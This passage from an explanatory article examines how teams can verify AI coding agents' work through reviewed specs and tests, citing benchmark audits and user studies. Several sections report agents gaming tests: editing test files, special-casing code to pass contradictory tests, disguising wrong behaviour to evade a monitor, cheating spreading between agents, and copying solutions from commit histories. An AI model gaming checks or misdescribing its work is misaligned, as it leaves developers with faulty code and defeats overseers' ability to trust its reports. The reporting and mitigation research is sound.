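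The agents worked from bug reports and requests, which are often much vaguer than a spec that someone has reviewed. METR's study therefore measures how much passing the tests is worth by itself, and a team that also approves a careful spec could do better. A bugfix spec in Kiro, for instance, records what must stay the same, which might have prevented some of the damage to other code. Writing down a project's standards would help less if agents ignored them, as they often did with the standing instructions in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*

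### Whether current agents would do better

METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises the code after getting comments. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. Maintainers also couldn't run the tests, and they may have recognised human patches that their projects had merged.

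The limit of one attempt matters less for upstream review than for judging the agents. If nobody reads the code, nobody tells the agent that its patch passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Feedback from the tests wouldn't help, because these patches had already passed them.

All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rejection rate describes older models. Agents have since become much better at passing tests. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. It is less clear whether the patches that pass have also improved. METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR counted only the best models of their time.

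Merge records from public projects can't settle the question. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests from five agents and found that projects had merged 71% of them. The researchers then read 562 of the unmerged ones. No person had engaged with 228 of these, another 142 duplicated existing work, and 99 failed automated checks. Only 34 failed mainly because the code was wrong or incomplete in some other way. This looks much better for the agents than METR's result, but a project can merge a patch without anyone reading it, so some of the merged patches may contain the same faults that METR's maintainers found.

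Reviewers say they don't accept passing tests as proof. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. For AI-written changes, 55.2% said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. They also said that they relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes and put more effort into inspecting the tests. These answers are self-reported, and the surveys in earlier sections suggest that many people read less carefully when there is a lot to review.

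### Tests that contradict the task

METR's agents couldn't tailor their patches to the tests because they never saw them. Under upstream review, the agent can often see the approved tests, and it keeps working until they pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured what agents do when they can pass the tests only by disobeying the written task.

They took ordinary coding problems and changed the tests. Some versions had one wrong answer in the tests, and others had two tests that contradicted each other. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. A correct program fails that test, so any program that passes all the tests must break the spec. A pass is therefore clearer evidence of gaming than the gap that SpecBench measures.

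The instructions told agents to follow the spec and not to modify the tests. Even so, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong answer. On shorter, self-contained problems it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, while others left them alone and wrote code that treated the tested cases differently. These rates describe 2025 models, but the experiments also compared ways of preventing the behaviour:

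- Hiding the tests cut gaming to almost nothing, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary problems.
- Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from writing code to fit them.
- Allowing GPT-5 to stop and ask for a person reduced its rate from 54% to 9% on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.
- Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on the shorter problems with contradictory tests.

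Using another model to detect gaming was less reliable. On the SWE-bench tasks, the monitoring models caught 42–65% of it. In one case, the monitor missed the gaming because the agent had described the wrong behaviour as compatibility with older versions.

### Gaming by 2026 models

Two studies from autumn 2026 give rates for newer models. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, used ImpossibleBench's shorter problems. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small tasks of their own, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the spec. The table shows how often each model gamed a task with one wrong test:

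| Model | Ghosh | Ozer and Nti |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.3% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not tested | 65% |
| Kimi K3 | Not tested | 69% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Not tested | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 86% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Not tested | 100% |

Some newer models still game tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gamed 43% of the tasks in one study and none in the other. The studies used different tasks and instructions, and either difference could explain the gap. A team therefore can't assume that a model's rate in one study will hold for its own work.

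METR had trouble with the same behaviour when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. R&D World reports that METR detected more cheating than with any public model, and that OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, also acknowledges some cheating. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts. METR doesn't consider any of those figures reliable.

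Telling agents that code will be accepted if it passes the visible tests, which is almost exactly the rule upstream review follows, can make them more likely to game those tests. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents problems with one faulty test and forbade them to game it. When the instructions included this acceptance rule, 30 of 68 agents working alone gamed the test anyway. Without the rule, 4 of 68 did, though those agents belonged to teams that hadn't yet produced any work.

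Cheating can also spread when agents share their work. In Vaid's experiments with one OpenAI model, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one that was nearly always labelled as rejected. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so these figures don't show how often cheating would start by itself.

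Clear instructions can make agents much less likely to game tests. Ozer and Nti also told their agents that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They then added that the spec takes priority if a test contradicts it, and that reporting the conflict is an acceptable outcome. With those additions, none of the seven models gamed a test in 280 runs. The tasks were tiny and the contradiction was obvious, and the instruction can only work if the spec covers the behaviour.

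Agents can also pass tests by finding an existing solution instead of working one out. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that the best coding agents tend to do this on hard problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A copied fix may work, so this is a bigger problem for a benchmark than for a team. But it makes high scores a poor guide to how an agent will handle a new feature that has no solution to copy.

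### Tests that reject correct code

METR looked at patches that had passed the tests, so its main comparison could reveal only tests that were too lenient. OpenAI instead looked at problems that o3, one of its older models, often failed to solve. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers independently examined each of 138 such problems, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them.

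In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required particular implementation details. One problem called for a tool to read type labels in code, and its tests tried to load a function named `get_annotation`. The description didn't mention that name, so a correct solution that used a different one would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that wasn't in the description. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three bugs.

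The 59.4% applies only to those 138 problems. It amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 are flawed. That is well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated. METR found much less of this fault. When its maintainers read patches that had failed the tests, they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 problems. But neither group chose its sample at random, and OpenAI deliberately looked at problems that its model kept failing.

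OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems, including the tests, and keeping the 500 that seemed sound. If at least 82 faulty ones passed that review, one busy reviewer approving an agent's tests will probably miss some too.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set), while five engineers reading each flagged task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI puts the overall share at about 30%. It found overly strict tests, missing requirements, and descriptions that contradicted the tests, which is the same conflict that ImpossibleBench creates deliberately.

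The second audit also found tests lenient enough to accept an incomplete solution. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review that relied on agents. This fits what Yang and colleagues found with instruction files. An agent can help review tests, but a person still needs to ask which cases the tests leave out.

OpenAI has an interest in these results because it sells models that score lower when a test wrongly rejects their work. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post by someone with no such interest, describes an audit of the whole benchmark that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Without the tasks whose main fault was lenient tests, OpenAI's two counts come to 23.3% and 24.7%, close to the top of that range.

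### What to check before approving tests

A person approving tests has to find out which faults they miss, and one way is to run them on deliberately faulty programs. In the refund example, an agent could write a version that changes the figure on the order page but sends no money. If both tests pass, the shop needs another test that checks for the payment. The method works only for faults that somebody thinks to plant. It might not have helped with vinext, whose tests never sent two requests at once.

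The approver also has to look for correct programs that would fail the tests. For each test, they can check that the spec has a sentence requiring the result and, if it doesn't, either add the requirement or drop the test. Having two agents write the feature independently also helps, because if one correct version passes a test and the other fails it, the test may be checking a detail that doesn't matter.

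A test that wrongly rejects good code wastes time and can also lead an agent to introduce a fault. Suppose someone mistypes the shop's first test, so that after a $30 refund on a $100 order it expects the page to show $60 left instead of $70. The agent's correct program fails the test. If the agent reports the error, a person can fix the test in a minute, but if it keeps working until everything passes, it may change the program to show the wrong balance, and the team will merge a fault that the test caused. Agents therefore need permission to stop and someone available to answer them.

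Finally, the approver has to know whether the agent can change the tests. The team can store the approved copy where the agent can't edit it and run that copy before merging. This is worth doing but would have stopped little of the gaming that Ozer and Nti saw, because agents edited the test file in only 27 of 467 cases and changed the program in the rest. A few hidden tests with different numbers, like StrongDM's hidden scenarios, would catch some of those changes. For example, a program that gets the balance right only for a $30 refund on a $100 order will fail a test with a $25 refund on an $80 order.

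Checking the tests properly takes time. If it adds 0.2 hours per change to the 0.4 hours for reading a spec in the earlier formula, the largest possible gain falls from 2.5 times to about 1.7 times (1/0.6).

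## Experiments on catching a misread request

Approving tests takes time, but a test can reveal a misunderstanding. The shop manager might overlook a sentence that lets staff refund any sum, yet object at once to a test in which someone enters a refund of $37.50. Several experiments have examined whether concrete tests, explicit specs or a program's results help people notice such mistakes.

### Choosing between programs by example

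TiCoder, a research tool led by Microsoft, is older than most of today's coding agents. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) described an early version, and Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried a later one with users. It asks people about tests before it shows them any code:

1. The user describes a function in ordinary English.
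2. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
4. It shows the user the test that best separates the programs and asks whether that test is right.
5. The user accepts the test, rejects it or says the case is undefined. In one version, they can also supply the correct answer.
6. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the user's answer. It then asks about another test or shows the remaining programs.

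In one of the paper's examples, the user wants a function that checks whether a text contains "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". Suppose the model writes program A, which accepts exactly two sequences, and program B, which accepts two or more.

| Text | Program A | Program B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa_bb | Accepts | Accepts | 0/2 = 0 |
| aa_bb_cc | Rejects | Accepts | 1/1 = 1 |

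To score a test, TiCoder sorts the programs into those that pass and those that fail, then divides the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger one. Both programs treat "aa_bb" the same way, so asking about it would not help choose between them. TiCoder asks about "aa_bb_cc" instead. If the user says the function should reject it, TiCoder discards program B, and the user has clarified a point they may not have realised their request left open.

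This works only if the candidate programs differ. If they all ignore loyalty points, every test on loyalty points scores zero, and TiCoder has no basis for choosing one to show the user. Candidates written from a spec that contains a misreading would all share it, as would the three competing attempts in Jain's proposal. A team using this method would therefore do better to generate the candidates from the original request, before anyone approves a spec.

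### How people and simulated users did

Fakhoury and colleagues gave 15 programmers three short Python tasks, each with a different assistant. Every task had five candidate programs, of which four were faulty. Participants had to find the correct one:

| What the assistant did before showing programs | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it showed all five | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Asked whether each of two tests was right | 84% | 284 seconds |
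| Asked for the expected result of each of two tests | 64% | 254 seconds |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the other differences in accuracy and time were not. Participants reported less mental effort with either kind of question. Discarding programs explains only part of the improvement. After correct answers, three or four programs remained, so a random guess would be right 25–33% of the time instead of 20%.

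Some participants got the tests themselves wrong. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3, which led TiCoder to discard the correct program.

Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted a test that wrongly gave 3 as the answer. Upstream review carries the same risk, because the agent often drafts the tests and the approver sees its answer first. An approver could work out a few results before looking at the agent's. They would make mistakes too, but a disagreement would be a reason to check again.

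The study doesn't directly test whether people notice a misread request, because participants were matching programs to a clear request. The researchers made sure participants understood what each function should do, and their description of the underscore task stated that there should be two sequences.

To test TiCoder on more problems, the researchers replaced the user with a program that answered questions using the correct solution. They report that up to five answers raised the share of problems solved by about 46 percentage points on average. However, the gains in their results table average about 33.5 points. The gains range from 35 to 54 points for the weaker models and from 16 to 22 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These figures are upper bounds because the simulated user never makes a mistake.

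Today's models would probably gain less on problems this small, since they write fewer faulty programs. But even a better model can't determine from an ambiguous request which of two reasonable meanings the user intended.

### From example tests to formal specifications

Shuvendu Lahiri, who worked on TiCoder, later broadened the idea in *Intent Formalization* (2026). The paper argues that the main challenge is to turn informal requests into specifications a computer can check. Tests that rule out likely misreadings are the lightest option. A team that needs more reliability can write a full formal specification and prove that the code meets it, or use a specialised language from which a tool generates correct code.

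Lahiri also surveys work in which AI writes postconditions, statements of what must be true when a function finishes. Some of these caught real bugs that earlier methods had missed. For the shop, the rule that refunds never total more than the customer paid could be a postcondition, but the manager would still have to judge whether such rules capture what they wanted.

Rosa, Moreno-Lumbreras and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs*, plan to study this human step. Each participant will write or edit a spec for one programming problem, correct the tests that a model derives from it, and then have the model write the code. Everyone will follow the same process, so the study won't show how much reviewing the tests helps.

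### Writing down the unstated rules

A more explicit spec might prevent some misreadings. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this with 72 people who had studied requirements engineering. Each wrote one Python function with the free version of ChatGPT-4o, now an old model. Half wrote a function to suggest meeting times, and the other half wrote one to check whether limited resources could satisfy a set of requests.

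The task descriptions left some rules unstated. One group could start prompting straight away. A second first filled in a basic template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third used a detailed template that also asked for edge cases, forbidden behaviour, rules for breaking ties, and invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each function:

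| Average result | No required spec | Basic spec | Detailed spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests failed, out of 33 | 21.5 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
| Failure rate: omitted constraints | 76% | 71% | 51% |
| Failure rate: broken invariants | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Failure rate: unsupported assumptions | 58% | 50% | 24% |
| Failure rate: edge cases | 48% | 48% | 31% |
| Failure rate: tie-breaking | 8% | 0% | 0% |

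The basic spec made little difference, while the detailed one cut failures by 47%. Functions written from detailed specs still failed about a third of the tests, and only one of the 24 passed them all. The difference between the groups was large in the simple comparison. In a model that adjusted for the task, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

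The detailed template also gave participants a strong hint, because its headings included constraints, invariants, edge cases and tie-breaking, which were four of the five categories the hidden tests covered. A team can use such a checklist too, but they can't learn from it which rules their customers care about. Onagh and Nayebi based the tests partly on rules they considered plausible, and participants had no customer to ask. The experiment is therefore better evidence about specification gaps than about misread intent.

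The researchers tried to find out which parts of a spec helped most. Invariants and forbidden behaviour were associated with more passed tests, and acceptance criteria with fewer. These results may only reflect which template people used, so they may not count against tools built around acceptance criteria. The basic template includes acceptance criteria, while the detailed one, as printed, doesn't. The figures for invariants and forbidden behaviour are identical, probably because the same participants wrote both.

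Writing a detailed spec also made people more cautious about the code. Participants who weren't required to write a spec overestimated the share of hidden tests their code would pass by 23 percentage points, while those who wrote detailed specs underestimated it by 22. Onagh and Nayebi describe this as better calibration, although the two errors are almost the same size. Underestimating is safer, because it wastes time on unneeded checks, while people who overestimate their code may release it with bugs.

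A detailed spec helps only if the model receives it. On average, participants with detailed specs mentioned 60% of the specified elements in their prompts. Tools such as Spec Kit and Kiro can avoid many of these omissions by giving the agent the whole spec file.

After the first version, everyone had to add a new rule, such as no meetings after 15:00 on Fridays. Four of the 24 functions with detailed specs then failed tests they had previously passed, compared with two in each of the other groups. Eight cases in total are too few to show whether detailed specs make later changes safer.

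### Noticing a fault when the checks pass

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. They had a correct spec from the start, but in two of the tasks the agent's code broke a requirement and still passed the required checks. The instructions had explained that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could reread the requirements, inspect and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

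One task was to add up a member's charges. The requirements said to subtract refunds, but the agent's code left them out of the total. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a cancelled charge revealed the error. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should have been zero.

One participant's data for a final task was missing, which left 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

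| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 attempts) | Round 2 (35 attempts) | Total (71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Corrected it after these steps | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Corrected it by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

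Participants corrected the defect in 39% of attempts. Under pure upstream review, they would have accepted the code as soon as it passed the checks and missed all 71 defects. Reviewing the result was unreliable but much better than relying on those checks.

Most people who missed a defect had made some effort to check the code. They often reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. When participants did have such evidence, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 attempts. They mainly struggled to choose an example that would expose the defect, a step TiCoder tries to automate.

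The people who found the right example themselves may have been better programmers, so showing it to everyone might not raise recognition to 30 in 35. Advanced programmers corrected 57% of silent defects, compared with 17% for beginners, though each group had only six or seven people. People with more experience of AI agents did no better.

Before the second round, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They were no more likely to do extra checks in that round, but they recognised 54% of the defects, up from 31%, and corrected 51%, up from 28%. The feedback may have taught them what to look for, but they also had more practice by then, and one participant said the results made them suspect a trap. The study had no comparison group that went without feedback, so its results can't separate these explanations.

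Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 attempts that missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants corrected the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. A team could therefore learn more by looking at the examples a reviewer tried than by asking how confident the reviewer is.

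People may also start checking less carefully soon after the agent does well. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, it would be a problem for teams whose agents are usually right.

### Having the agent ask before it starts

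People would have less to notice if the agent pointed out the ambiguity itself. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, added a review step to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When Codex reads a plan it intends to carry out, this step prompts it to look for unsettled choices that could substantially change the result. If it finds one, it must ask the user before continuing with work that depends on the answer.

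The researchers tried this on one plan for configuring a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The plan was to measure both accuracy and recall, the share of positive cases the classifier finds, but it didn't specify which mattered more. At one setting, accuracy was 70% and recall was 100%. At another, accuracy rose to 80% but recall fell to 33%. If the classifier screened for a disease, the more accurate setting would miss about two out of three patients who had it.

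Without the review step, Codex chose accuracy and explained its assumption only after delivering the configuration. With the step, it first asked the user to choose. The user also chose accuracy, but asking could have prevented a bad result if the user had cared more about recall.

Sun and colleagues ran this task once in each condition, and the task was deliberately ambiguous. They also compared Codex with and without their software on four other tasks, but those comparisons covered changes made during the work or conclusions reached afterwards. The case shows that Codex can raise a consequential ambiguity when prompted, but not how often it would do so on ordinary plans.

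If an agent asks too often, users may stop reading its questions. In a related test, the researchers gave models recordings of real coding sessions and asked whether the agent had made a choice that the user should check. With the researchers' method, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the sessions that contained such a choice and 16% of those that didn't. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%, respectively.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 sessions contain a choice the user should check. GLM-5.3 would flag 54 of them, along with 144 (16%) of the other 900. Only 27% of its 198 alerts would be useful, and it would miss 46 choices. Luna would miss only six but raise 756 unnecessary alerts. These rates come from judgements about finished work and could differ for questions about a plan.

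### From one function to a whole feature

As in these experiments, a person approving a feature's spec compares what they want with something the model has produced. The main difference is size. Participants in the studies by Fakhoury and Dissanayake worked on single functions and spent minutes on each. In Aviator's trial, reviewers had a spec with 65 checkable items, from which the agent wrote about 6,000 lines of code.

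Participants in the TiCoder study answered two questions per function. Two questions for each of Aviator's 65 items would make 130. At half a minute each, an invented figure, they would take 65 minutes, which a team could spare. But the items can also affect each other, and 65 items form 65 × 64/2 = 2,080 pairs. In most pairs the items are unrelated, but someone has to find the few pairs that do interact, such as refunds and loyalty points. Fakhoury and colleagues doubt that their method would work where tests need complicated software that the user can't easily check.

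Plain-language examples may be easier to check. The shop manager can't judge a payment test written in code, but could say whether staff should be able to type in $37.50, or what should happen when two people refund the same order at once. These questions would expose the misreading and the double refund.

The experiments also differ from real work in who set the task. Participants had to learn what the researchers wanted, while a requester already knows at least part of what they want. The manager might recognise the wrong refund screen immediately, where a participant would have to remember a line in the instructions. A requester can discuss the spec with colleagues and take longer than 15 minutes. However, a requester may not have decided what they want until they see the software working, whereas the researchers fixed the correct answer in advance.

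None of these experiments gave people an agent-written spec for a whole feature, planted a misreading in it and counted how many noticed. A direct test could do this with the people who made the original requests. One group would read only the spec, a second would also see examples chosen to show how the likely interpretations differ, and a third would try the finished software. If the second group caught nearly as many misreadings as the third, teams could use such examples to catch more misunderstandings before the agent writes the code.
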